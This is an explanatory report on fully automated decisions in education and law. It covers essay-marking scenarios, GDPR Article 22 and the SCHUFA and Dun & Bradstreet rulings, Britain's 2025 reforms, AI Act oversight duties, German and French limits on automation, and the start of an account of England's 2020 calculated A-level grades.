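# Trust in Fully Automated Decisions Without Human Supervision in Education and Law

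## What a fully automated decision is, and the legal relationships it enters

A fully automated decision is one that software makes about a person without any human judging that person's case. Schools, universities, exam boards and public agencies use such decisions to grade exams, assign school places, transfer teachers, pay grants and reclaim money. In *Germany*, a report on that country's administrative law, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) trace the automation of routine mass procedures in finance, welfare and personnel management back to the 1960s. German federal law has allowed authorities to issue decisions with no official involved only since 2017.

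Most such decisions attract no attention. Some have led to protests, court cases and refunds, and bad software only partly explains why. The usual response is to propose putting a person back into the process, but whether that helps depends on what the person does.

### One essay, marked three ways

Suppose a university student hands in an essay and receives 38 out of 100, where the pass mark is 40.

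In one version, software processes the essay overnight, produces the 38 and writes it into her record. No lecturer sees the essay. This is a fully automated decision, even though people bought the software, wrote the marking criteria and chose the old essays that served as examples. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) make the same distinction in *Evolving AI-based automation*, an article on European administrative law. In their account, human intervention matters only if it produces the final decision, so designing or training the system doesn't count.

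In another version, the software produces the same 38 and sends a lecturer a list of 120 marks, which she approves with one click. She has formally made the decision, but if she spent an hour on the list, she had thirty seconds per essay and probably opened none of them. Meaningful human involvement is review by a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. European and British data protection law both use a test of this kind to decide when a decision counts as automated. Without such review, her approval only adds her name to the software's result. Galetta and Hofmann compare the arrangement to a *trompe-l'œil*, a painting that tricks the eye, because the official is "pushing the final button" on a result that is virtually impossible to double-check. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, cites evidence in its *ADM impact assessment*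 (2026) that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

In the last version, the lecturer reads the essay and settles on 38. Software then suggests 44, because essays with similar features usually scored higher. She rereads it and keeps her mark. This is decision support, in which software proposes an outcome for a human to judge before it takes effect. The human may come to approve proposals without judging them, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Galetta and Hofmann add a reason that has little to do with psychology. An official who departs from the system's output has to redo the research by hand and defend the result, while an official who agrees has nothing more to do. If the university makes the lecturer write a paragraph each time she overrides the software, she'll override it less, however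 sceptical she is.

Decision support can do harm even when a human decides. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, a risk assessment system helped drive thousands of families into debt although it did not take the decisions (Palmiotto, 2024). Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?* studies automated systems in migration and asylum, where software seldom takes the final decision, and sorts the supporting systems by what they do. Some assign cases to officials (triage), some flag people for investigation (suspicion), and some generate material for the file (evidence). The same categories apply in a university, where software may route an appeal to a particular member of staff, flag an essay for possible cheating, or produce the similarity report that a misconduct panel reads.

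A procedure can mix all of these. In *What's in the Box?*, a University of Copenhagen paper on the duty to explain administrative decisions, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) separate the decision from the appeal and point out that either may be human, automated or a combination. For example, software might mark an essay and a lecturer might hear the appeal. An institution can also automate only favourable decisions. Palmiotto reports that Norway's immigration directorate lets software complete certain residence and citizenship cases when the outcome is approval, while a caseworker handles the rest. Human oversight is the general term for arrangements that let people monitor, correct, stop or override an automated system. It covers all these designs, so a student learns very little from the term alone.

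### Trust, reliance and legitimacy

The student with a mark of 38 books a resit. She is relying on the mark, meaning that she acts on the system's output, and she would do so whether or not she believed it, because the mark counts under the university's regulations. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that machine outputs can acquire authority in this way, through delegation and organisational rules. High use of a system is therefore poor evidence that people trust it.

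Trust is a person's willingness to be bound by a decision-maker they cannot fully check, because they expect it to act properly. A decision-maker is trustworthy if it deserves that expectation. A student may trust a marking system that penalises her dialect, or distrust one that marks better than her lecturers do. Raising trust is therefore a doubtful aim in itself, because an institution that does so without improving the system makes its students easier to mistreat.

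Legitimacy is a property of the decision. A decision is legitimate in the normative sense if those affected ought to accept it even when it goes against them, and in the perceived sense if they do accept it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the perceived sense, drawn from political sociology, in which people believe that those with power over them exercise it rightfully. He argues that good performance doesn't secure this belief, citing social media platforms, which gave people far more access and reach than older media but still faced a crisis over who had entitled a few firms to set the rules. This example concerns private companies and public speech, so it applies only loosely to exam marks, but the logical point fully applies, since students can reject an accurate mark or accept a biased one. Surveys and experiments can measure whether people accept a decision, but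 showing that they ought to accept it requires an argument.

### Grounds for accepting an unwelcome decision

Evidence that the software is accurate could persuade the student to accept her 38, but an essay has no answer key, so the best a developer can usually show is that the software agrees with human markers. Olsen and colleagues explain that developers give an algorithm a training set of cases that people have already classified, and the algorithm computes rules that reproduce the classification. For a pass/fail decision, the test is to count how many essays both the examiners and the software failed, how many both passed, and how many errors went in each direction. Software can score well on this test and still use a bad rule, because the algorithm may pick up features that predict the outcome but have no legal bearing on it. The paper's examples include gender, income and a characteristic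 way of using punctuation.

Equal treatment seems to be the strongest argument for automated marking, since the same program marks all 120 essays to the same standard at any hour. Galetta and Hofmann credit pre-programmed rules with this advantage where many officials handle mass claims, but warn that learning systems may trade some consistency for flexibility. Even with fixed rules, a flaw in the program affects everyone in the same position, whereas a harsh lecturer harms only her own group. A program that marks down the sentence patterns of second-language writers does so uniformly, but uniform application is no defence for a neutral-looking criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

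A hearing gives people a chance to put their side of the case. Software can process only the inputs its designers provided for, and there may be no field for explaining that a piece of work was written in a hospital corridor. German law partly addresses this. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, an authority that automates its decisions must still consider facts a party reports if they matter to the individual case and the automatic procedure would miss them. Taxpayers can use a special section of the return to ask for an official's attention. The other German procedural codes don't specify how to request it, so people may struggle to use this right.

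These writers disagree most about the reasons an authority must give for a decision. Olsen and colleagues say that reasons show the decision is lawful, make the decision-maker test the facts against the rules, and let an appeal body review the result. They argue that an adequate explanation states the legal basis, the important facts and the link between them. In their view, it need not describe the algorithm, just as a caseworker need not describe her neurons, and existing law gives no basis for holding machines to a stricter standard than people. Galetta and Hofmann would also require the authority to disclose that it used an automated system, which databases the system drew on, and information about the system itself. They worry about tools that construct a plausible reason for an opaque system's output afterwards, because the real considerations may have been different.

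That worry seems to weaken the neuron comparison. By Olsen and colleagues' account, Danish law requires an explanation to be truthful and to set out the grounds that led to the decision. When a lecturer writes "the argument in part two does not follow", the student can ask her which step fails, and a lecturer who can't answer has a reason to change the mark. A flaw in a comment that software generates after the mark is fixed gives no such reason, because even a sensible comment may have nothing to do with the 38. Olsen and colleagues' case is stronger for the system they actually propose, in which software drafts and a caseworker issues the decision and answers for it in ordinary language.

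The next ground is an answerable person. Somebody has to be able to say "I decided this, and I was wrong". Olsen and colleagues describe the familiar fear that if people rubber-stamp the machine's drafts, nobody is accountable. They reply that the authority remains fully responsible, and that rubber-stamping does damage only if the drafts are of lower legal quality than human work. This is a fair point about quality, but it is less satisfying to a student who wants to talk to whoever failed her and finds that nobody has read her essay.

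The last element is a remedy. Contestability is the practical ability to learn the grounds of a decision, challenge them and have the decision changed. A student lacks it if the only review is running the essay through the same program again, or if an appeal succeeds only after the course has filled up. Abiri calls for accessible ways to challenge decisions, impartial review and effective redress, including fixing the rule when the rule caused the error. He draws on procedural-justice research, associated above all with the psychologist Tom Tyler, which finds that people more readily accept even adverse decisions when authorities explain themselves in ways that signal neutrality, respect and a chance to be heard. Tyler's finding concerns perceived legitimacy rather than accuracy, so a courteous hearing may lead a student to accept a mark that is still wrong.

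### Rules and discretion

The essay requires three decisions. It came in two days late, and the regulations deduct five marks per day. Software can apply this penalty from two timestamps, and anyone can check the result on paper. The student had also asked for an extension, which the department may grant "where appropriate". That decision requires discretion, the legal room to choose between outcomes or to weigh the individual case. Marking the essay, whether a person or software does it, requires expert evaluation.

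German law bases its limit on automation on this difference. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. A margin of appreciation is room for assessment that courts review only in a limited way, and exam marking is a textbook example. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find that few decisions in practice meet these conditions, among them broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. They also list student aid among the mass procedures where authorities mainly use artificial intelligence, and note that online multiple-choice exams lend themselves to full automation. Norway has gone further with student finance. Galetta and Hofmann cite scholars who put the automated share of applications to the State Educational Loan Fund above 70 per cent.

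The limit comes from how software gets from facts to outcome. Olsen and colleagues use the example of a Danish benefit for parents who care for a child with a "serious, chronic or long-term" illness. In a rule-based system, experts write a table of qualifying illnesses and accept a doctor's statement as proof for any illness not in the table. An official can read those rules, correct them and quote them in a letter. The table needs revision whenever medicine changes, and until then a parent whose child has a newly discovered disease depends on the doctor's statement. In a learning system, the algorithm infers the table from past cases instead of having experts write it, and it also picks up whatever habits, good or bad, the past caseworkers had.

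The first method fixes the choice in advance for everyone, and the second predicts what earlier officials would have chosen, so no one exercises discretion when an individual case is decided. This doesn't matter for a late penalty, because the regulation already determines the penalty. For the extension, it means that no one considers whether this student's circumstances are appropriate, although the word "appropriate" was meant to require that judgment.

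Galetta and Hofmann think the line between discretion and interpretation is too unclear to base a statute on, because legal language is open in so many ways. In their view, even a programmer who codes a supposedly fixed rule is interpreting it. German scholars have found hard cases on both sides of the line. A term such as "prevailing public interest" leaves the authority no discretion, and courts can review it fully, yet an algorithm cannot apply it. Conversely, some scholars would allow automation where an authority has discretion but its own internal guidelines leave it little choice. A very detailed marking scheme moves essay marking in that direction, though the marking then usually favours what a scheme can list.

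Bavaria dropped the restriction from its own 2022 law. Its authorities must instead check decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness and objectivity, and must offer people personal advice and hearings. That approach is easier to keep up to date, but it relies on the authority to notice when a decision needed judgement. The German federal test works fairly well in clear cases but is crude in borderline ones. It would allow software to deduct the ten marks for lateness, but not to decide the extension alone.

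### Who can complain to whom

The student's practical position depends on her legal relationship with whoever made the decision. This section uses English arrangements as its example. Other countries divide responsibilities differently, and many treat teachers and universities as part of the state.

| Relationship | Typical decision | Main body of law | Where a complaint goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil and school authority | Refusal of a school place | Education and public law | Independent appeal panel, then judicial review |
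| Candidate and exam board | A grade in a school-leaving exam | Exam regulation and public law | Review and appeal at the board, usually through the school, then the regulator Ofqual on procedure |
| Student and university | An essay mark or a misconduct finding | Contract, consumer and public law | Internal appeal, then the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, or a court |
| Teacher and employer | A transfer, rating or dismissal | Employment and equality law | Internal grievance, then an employment tribunal |
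| Student and grant agency | A grant, loan or demand for repayment | Public law on student support | Appeal within the agency, then an independent assessor, or judicial review |
| Citizen and public agency | A benefit or tax assessment | Administrative law | Internal review, then a tribunal |
| Litigant and court | A judgment or order | Procedural law and the right to a fair trial | A higher court |

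These routes offer different remedies. An appeal panel can order the school to admit the child. Ofqual checks whether an exam board (formally an awarding organisation) followed its procedures, but doesn't re-mark the paper. A university student can complain about an unfair process, but neither the adjudicator nor a court will redo an academic judgement, meaning an assessment for which an expert's opinion is essential. This restraint makes sense only if an expert formed an opinion, and no one did in the overnight version of the essay example.

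Data protection law applies to every row of the table. It governs the use of personal data, and Palmiotto notes that its rules on automated decisions apply to public and private decision-makers alike. The student can ask the university what data it holds on her, and can complain to the data protection regulator as well as to the adjudicator. Pupils have the same rights against their school, and teachers against their employer.

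The table leaves out the company that sold the software. The student has a contract with the university, and the university has one with the supplier, but the student usually has no direct legal relationship with the supplier. Data protection law may place duties on the supplier because it often handles her data, but her appeal is against the university. The university may not know why the program failed her with a 38, and the supplier may treat the explanation as a trade secret. For public authorities, Galetta and Hofmann hold that the same legal standards apply whether officials wrote the program or bought it. An institution that wants to be able to explain its decisions therefore has to secure access to the necessary information when it signs the purchase contract.

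A court owes a litigant more than an agency owes a citizen: an independent judge, a hearing for both sides and, as a rule, a reasoned judgment. Even so, some court procedures are automated. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer mention Germany's automated order in civil procedure, which lets a creditor obtain a demand for payment without a judge examining whether the debt exists. The debtor can stop the order by objecting, without giving grounds, and the creditor must then prove the claim in ordinary proceedings. The student cannot cancel her mark of 38 just by objecting, because it stands until someone at the university agrees to change it.

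## European and British rules on decisions made without a human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives the student whose essay received 38 some rights independent of her contract and the university's appeal procedure. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Britain kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote this part of it in 2025. Under the EU rule, a university needs a specific justification before software may decide alone. Under the British rule, it usually needs only the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, but it must let the student challenge the result. The EU's AI Act adds duties to supervise the software, but no general right to have a person make the decision.

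### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A university that lets software alone decide marks with such effects therefore breaks the law unless it can rely on an exception, even if no student objects.

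The prohibition applies only where three conditions hold: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the CJEU reads the word broadly enough to include a number, such as an estimate of how likely someone is to repay a loan, so a mark of 38 should count. The university also can't argue that an essay isn't personal data, because the same court held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's written exam answers, and the examiner's comments on them, are the candidate's personal data.

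Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applied the same wording until 2026 and did not interpret "solely" so literally that a single click by a person would exempt a decision from the article. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, a process falls outside the rule if someone weighs up and interprets the software's result before applying it to the individual, but not if someone only types in the data.

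The condition about effects excludes trivial decisions. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, give two examples of serious ones: automatically refusing an online credit application, and recruiting online without human intervention. A mark that ends a student's degree clearly belongs with these. A mark of 38 that leads to a resit probably does too, since the student loses time and perhaps a place on a later course. Getting 64 instead of 66 usually wouldn't be serious enough.

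Article 22 permits a fully automated decision only when it is necessary for a contract between the person and the institution, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. The contract exception looks weak for essays that software marks overnight, because lecturers marked essays long before the software existed. A provider of a free online course with 50,000 participants could more plausibly claim that it couldn't run the course without automated marking. Consent is weak for a different reason. Students must be free to refuse, so the university would need to let them choose a lecturer's mark on equal terms.

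That leaves legal authorisation, the most natural route for a school authority, a grant agency or a public university. The CJEU requires the authorising law to contain safeguards that oblige the institution to use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccurate data, keep the risk of error low and prevent discrimination. The processing must still respect the GDPR's general principles, including fairness, accuracy and using no more data than necessary.

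Whichever exception applies, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. They exercise these rights after the software has decided. If software marks the work of 120 students overnight and three ask for a lecturer, the university may leave the other 117 marks unchanged. The GDPR therefore allows a good deal of full automation, as long as the institution has one of the three grounds and answers those who complain.

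The GDPR sets stricter conditions for "special categories" of sensitive data, including health, religion and ethnic origin. Software that decided the student's extension request from a doctor's letter would be using health data. The university would need her explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects her rights.

Pupils can also cite Recital 71 of the GDPR, which states that a fully automated decision of this kind should not concern a child. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding in the way articles are, and Article 22 contains no separate rule for children. A law that lets software assign school places is therefore not automatically invalid, but its safeguards should be stronger than those for adults.

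### A score that settles someone else's decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called *SCHUFA*, after a private German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the company to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

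The CJEU held that a SCHUFA score is itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The referring court in Wiesbaden had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. A company can therefore make a decision under Article 22 even though another company refuses the loan. Had the CJEU ruled otherwise, OQ would have had nobody to ask about the score, because SCHUFA could have replied that it decided nothing, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

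The ruling didn't ban credit scoring. As the law firm Michalsons notes, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether a German exemption covered it. That court had already expressed doubts, because the German provision regulated how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them.

Suppose a lecturer signs off every mark the software gives, and over two years she has approved 1,200 and changed three. Her university says that she is the examiner and the software only advises her. On the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, that argument doesn't help the university much. The software's mark of 38 plays the determining role, so it may already be the decision, in which case the university needs a contract, a law or consent to justify it.

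The university could point out that *SCHUFA* involved three parties, but this would help it little. The credit agency was responsible for its own data processing, whereas a supplier of marking software often works on the university's behalf. The student can then send her questions to the university, which is responsible for both the score and the final mark, so the gap in legal protection that concerned the court doesn't arise. But if the software's score and the lecturer's approval form one process within the university, the student can argue that the whole process is solely automated, since nobody weighed up the result before applying it to her.

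On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that do the preparatory work for decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, a news item on his opinion. The judgment's reasoning could also apply to a plagiarism tool. If a misconduct panel finds against almost every student whose similarity score exceeds some threshold, the score may have determined the outcome of those cases before the panel met.

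Frequent agreement doesn't prove that the lecturer relies on the software. A lecturer who reads all 120 essays and agrees with 118 marks has the same agreement rate as one who reads none and corrects two obvious errors. In *SCHUFA* the CJEU didn't have to distinguish these cases, because the Wiesbaden court had already found that the score normally determined the outcome. A better test for essays is to have the lecturer mark thirty scripts without seeing the software's marks, then compare the two sets. The university could also insert a few deliberately wrong marks. If she approves a 38 for an essay that plainly deserves 65, the student can't treat her signature as evidence that the mark is right.

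### What the student may ask to know

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. For years lawyers disagreed over whether this meant an explanation of the individual result or only a general description of the system. The CJEU settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that people are entitled to an explanation of the individual result.

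A mobile phone company refused CK a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment properly, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the order, considered that the company had already done enough.

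CK sued, and the court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to hand over. He listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the company to disclose other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had applied the same rule.

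The CJEU held that a person is entitled to learn the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula alone doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step, because few people could understand either. The company can't use complexity as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

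For the student with 38, such an answer might be that the essay would have received 41 with two more references in its bibliography. This is short, she can understand it, and it gives her something to use in an appeal because it shows that the program counts references. But it doesn't establish that 41 would have been the right mark. It explains how the software reached its result, while whether two more references would make the essay better remains a matter of academic judgment.

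Olsen and colleagues would accept an explanation that doesn't describe the algorithm, while Galetta and Hofmann fear plausible reasons made up afterwards. The word "actually" matters for this disagreement. The CJEU agreed with Olsen and colleagues that nobody needs to receive the algorithm itself. But if one program sets a mark and a language model then writes a comment, that comment wouldn't satisfy the court unless it describes what the first program did.

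A supplier may still object that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the data protection authority or a court then sees the information and balances the interests. The supplier can't settle the matter by invoking secrecy. This remedy is slow for a student, though, because a resit takes place within weeks.

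The right is also limited to people who are subject to automated decisions, so a university may avoid it by convincing a court that the lecturer really decides. The student could then still obtain a copy of her data, including the lecturer's comments, but the GDPR wouldn't clearly entitle her to learn why the software proposed 38.

### Britain's right of challenge

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The new articles have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They do not apply retroactively, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so the older rule still governs a mark given overnight in January 2026.

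Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator's summary of the UK's move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British university that uses software to mark students' work needs one of the ordinary legal grounds that the UK GDPR requires for any use of personal data, such as a public task. It no longer has to show that the marking is necessary for a contract, authorised by a special law, or explicitly agreed to by the student.

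Article 22B keeps a narrower restriction for sensitive data. Software alone may make a significant decision using health data in only two cases. In the first, the person explicitly consents to that use. In the second, the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law, and a substantial public interest supports it. The extension request with the doctor's letter therefore remains difficult to automate fully, while the essay without sensitive data becomes easy to automate. The Act also rules out full automation when the decision-maker relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a set of pre-approved public-interest purposes for which an organisation doesn't have to weigh its interests against the person's.

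For every other significant automated decision, Article 22C requires the institution to give the person information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. EU law provides much the same protection where an exception permits the decision, but in Britain the institution doesn't need an exception.

The British text is firmer than the EU's in one respect, because Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A token signature therefore doesn't count as meaningful involvement under the statute's own wording, and courts don't need to extend it. The Act sets a far lower bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions aren't entirely automated if a human merely has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. By that standard, none of the 120 marks that the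 lecturer approves with one click would be entirely automated.

The regulator explained how it understands the general test in a draft of 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
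- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests

These criteria apply to each decision separately. If the lecturer samples twelve of the 120 essays, the other 108 marks remain automated, because the ICO doesn't accept occasional spot checks. It also doesn't count designing the system or entering the data as human involvement. The review has to happen before the institution applies the result, so a university can't claim that a lecturer was involved just because dissatisfied students may ask for a review afterwards. In the ICO's example of adequate involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before deciding on a warning. A school could treat a teacher's attendance record in the same way.

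The ICO's draft also lists "awarding grades" and personalised learning among the things that may significantly affect a person. It adds that a decision with little effect on most people can be significant for a child. It advises institutions that can't reliably tell serious cases from minor ones to apply the safeguards to all of them. This is sensible advice for marking, since the software won't show which student needed 40 to stay on the course.

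The draft is less convincing on what counts as a decision. The ICO excludes software that simply applies a rule set by a person, such as a business's advance choice of which payment cards to accept. The deduction for late work seems to be excluded too. But a formula with forty variables is also a rule that somebody set beforehand. In 2020 Ofqual, the exam regulator, claimed that no automated decision had taken place when a statistical model calculated England's grades. The ICO refers to "simple" rules, so it presumably wouldn't accept this argument for a complicated model, but it doesn't explain how complex a rule can be and still count as simple. Even a simple rule can do a lot of harm when the data are wrong. A student whose upload failed just before the deadline needs a person to look at her case at least as much as one who disputes a mark.

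The British test could also change without a new Act. Article 22D lets the government make regulations declaring that certain kinds of human involvement are or are not meaningful. If both Houses of Parliament agreed, it could in principle declare that approving a list of marks counts as meaningful involvement. Regulations may also add safeguards, but they can't remove the four listed in Article 22C.

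The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions has taken longer than planned. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final text would follow in the summer. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September, and on 13 November its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming. Since 12 May the regulator has also had a duty to prepare a statutory code on the subject. Mondaq doesn't expect the code to take effect before 2027. Once it does, courts will have to consider it in relevant cases, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance.

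A British student who doesn't complain is worse off than one in the EU. The EU prohibition protects students who never find out that software marked them, while much of the British protection depends on the student reading the notice, understanding it and contesting the result. Those with the most to lose from a wrong mark may be the least likely to do this. The gap narrows where an EU country has authorised the automation by law, because students there must also ask for a human to intervene. But a British university whose staff sign off the software's marks without checking them would lose under the plain words of the statute, whereas an EU university could at least try to argue that its case differs from *SCHUFA*.

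The EU may move closer to the British approach. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to set out when institutions may use fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three grounds of contract, law and explicit consent would remain. But a fully automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, so the fact that lecturers can mark essays would not by itself stop a university from relying on the contract ground. The proposal will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt it.

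### Supervision under the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to the risk of their intended use. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies whether or not a human makes the final decision, so it covers a program that helps a lecturer mark as well as one that marks alone overnight. But it applies only to AI, which roughly means software that infers from its input how to produce an output. A program that deducts five marks a day for late work under a rule written entirely by people falls outside the Act, though the GDPR still covers the data it uses.

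Annex III of the Act lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding on admission, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including where the result steers a person's further learning
- assessing the level of education that a person should receive or can access
- monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

Essay marking fits the entry on learning outcomes. Software that looks for machine-written text in coursework is harder to classify, because a take-home essay may not be a "test". The Act also exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions, including those that improve the result of a task a human has already completed. This could apply to the lecturer who decides on a mark of 38 before the software suggests 44. However, the exemption never applies to profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate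 someone, and whether essay marking counts as profiling is debatable.

In courts, the high-risk category covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It excludes software that only removes names from judgments. A recital adds that AI may support judges but shouldn't replace them, and that the final decision must remain a human activity. Like the GDPR's sentence about children, the recital guides interpretation but doesn't create a separate prohibition.

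Article 14 of the Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, which the Act expressly mentions. Experiments can test whether this awareness improves their decisions.

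Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a university, to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

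Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not require a person to decide each case. A university could appoint a well-trained lecturer to supervise a program that marks 4,000 essays. She would compare the distribution of marks with previous years, examine strange results and be able to stop the program at any time. This could satisfy both articles, yet almost all the essays would be marked without anyone reading them. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, these marks would still be solely automated decisions, and the university would need a contract, a law or consent to justify them.

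A department might instead have a lecturer read every essay and decide every mark after seeing the software's proposal, but not train her in how the system works or when it fails. Article 22 wouldn't prohibit these decisions, because a person makes them, but the department would still violate Article 26.

For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, Article 14 of the AI Act forbids the user to act on a match until two competent people have verified it separately. The Act has no similar rule for failed exams. This is defensible, because having two lecturers check every mark would remove much of the reason for buying the software. But students can't tell from a university's promise of "human oversight in accordance with the AI Act" whether a human read their work.

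Article 86 is more useful to her. If an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right also covers decisions that a human makes with the software's help, so it could fill the gap that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* leaves for the student whose lecturer signs. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and it doesn't entitle her to a new mark or to a review by another person.

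### German and French limits on full automation

Article 22 of the GDPR lets national law authorise automated decisions, so countries can set their own limits. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act is stricter than the GDPR. It allows full automation only where a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of appreciation. A student's explicit consent can justify a fully automated mark under the GDPR, but it is not enough under section 35a.

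The German limit also has a weakness, because it covers only decisions that a machine issues entirely by itself. If an official approves the software's proposal without reading the file, a human has formally issued the decision, and section 35a may no longer apply. The GDPR could still apply under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*. A German student in this position might have a better case under data protection law than under the statute written specifically for automated administration.

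France puts less emphasis on the type of decision and more on whether the authority can explain the algorithm. Article 47 of the French data protection act lets authorities fully automate individual administrative decisions that don't use sensitive data. Each decision must state that an algorithm produced it, or it is void. The authority must also keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm was applied in her case.

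Suppose a law leaves an authority some choice in how it ranks applicants for a course, and the authority adopts a fixed formula that weights grades at 60 per cent and an entrance test at 40 per cent. In Germany, the choice the law leaves is an obstacle to full automation. The French rule is easier to satisfy, because officials can show an applicant her two scores and how the formula combines them. But if a program adjusts its own weights after each year's intake, and nobody at the authority has checked and approved the new weights, the authority can hardly claim to control the changes. It may also be unable to explain why this year's applicant failed with scores that would have been enough last year.

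The French approach suits public bodies that want consistent rules and are willing to publish them. It gives less protection to someone whose circumstances the formula ignores, because a rule can be fully explained and still be wrong for that person. The German approach protects that person better at the outset, but it also excludes some uses that would be harmless. In Italy, courts have developed their own principles in disputes over the automated assignment of teachers.

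French law also bars authorities from deciding a challenge to an administrative decision by algorithm alone. If a program graded a student's essay, running the essay through the same program again would therefore not lawfully answer her appeal. The statute is stricter for courts, where no judicial decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may rest on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of their personality.

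## England's calculated exam grades of 2020

In August 2020, about 275,000 students in England received A-level grades for exams they had not sat. English students usually take A levels at 18, and universities make many offers conditional on the results. A statistical model designed by Ofqual, the exam regulator, determined most of the grades, and 39.1 per cent of all grades were lower than teachers had predicted. The government abandoned the model four days after results day.

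### What the teachers supplied

Gavin Williamson, the Education Secretary, announced on 18 March 2020 that the summer exams would not take place because of the coronavirus pandemic. On 31 March he directed Ofqual to standardise grades across schools and keep the grade distribution close to that of earlier years. This instruction largely fixed the number of A grades before any teacher had submitted a prediction.

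Schools and colleges then sent the exam boards a centre assessment grade and a rank order for every student in every subject. The centre assessment grade was their judgement of the grade the student would most likely have achieved in the exam. The rank order placed each student above or below the others with the same predicted grade. Two members of staff had to sign off the judgements, and schools were not allowed to tell students or parents what they had submitted.

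Ofqual wanted the rank order because teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting grades. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), Ofqual's technical report on the model, cites research suggesting that teachers get about half of their predictions right, set a third too high and a sixth too low. But predicted and actual grades correlate strongly, at between 0.76 and 0.85. A teacher who predicts one grade too high for every student still puts them in the right order. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' order and, in all but the smallest classes, worked out the grades in another way.

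### From a school's record to a student's grade

For each subject at each school, the model predicted what share of this year's students would reach a given grade or higher. The core formula is:

P = C + r(q − p)

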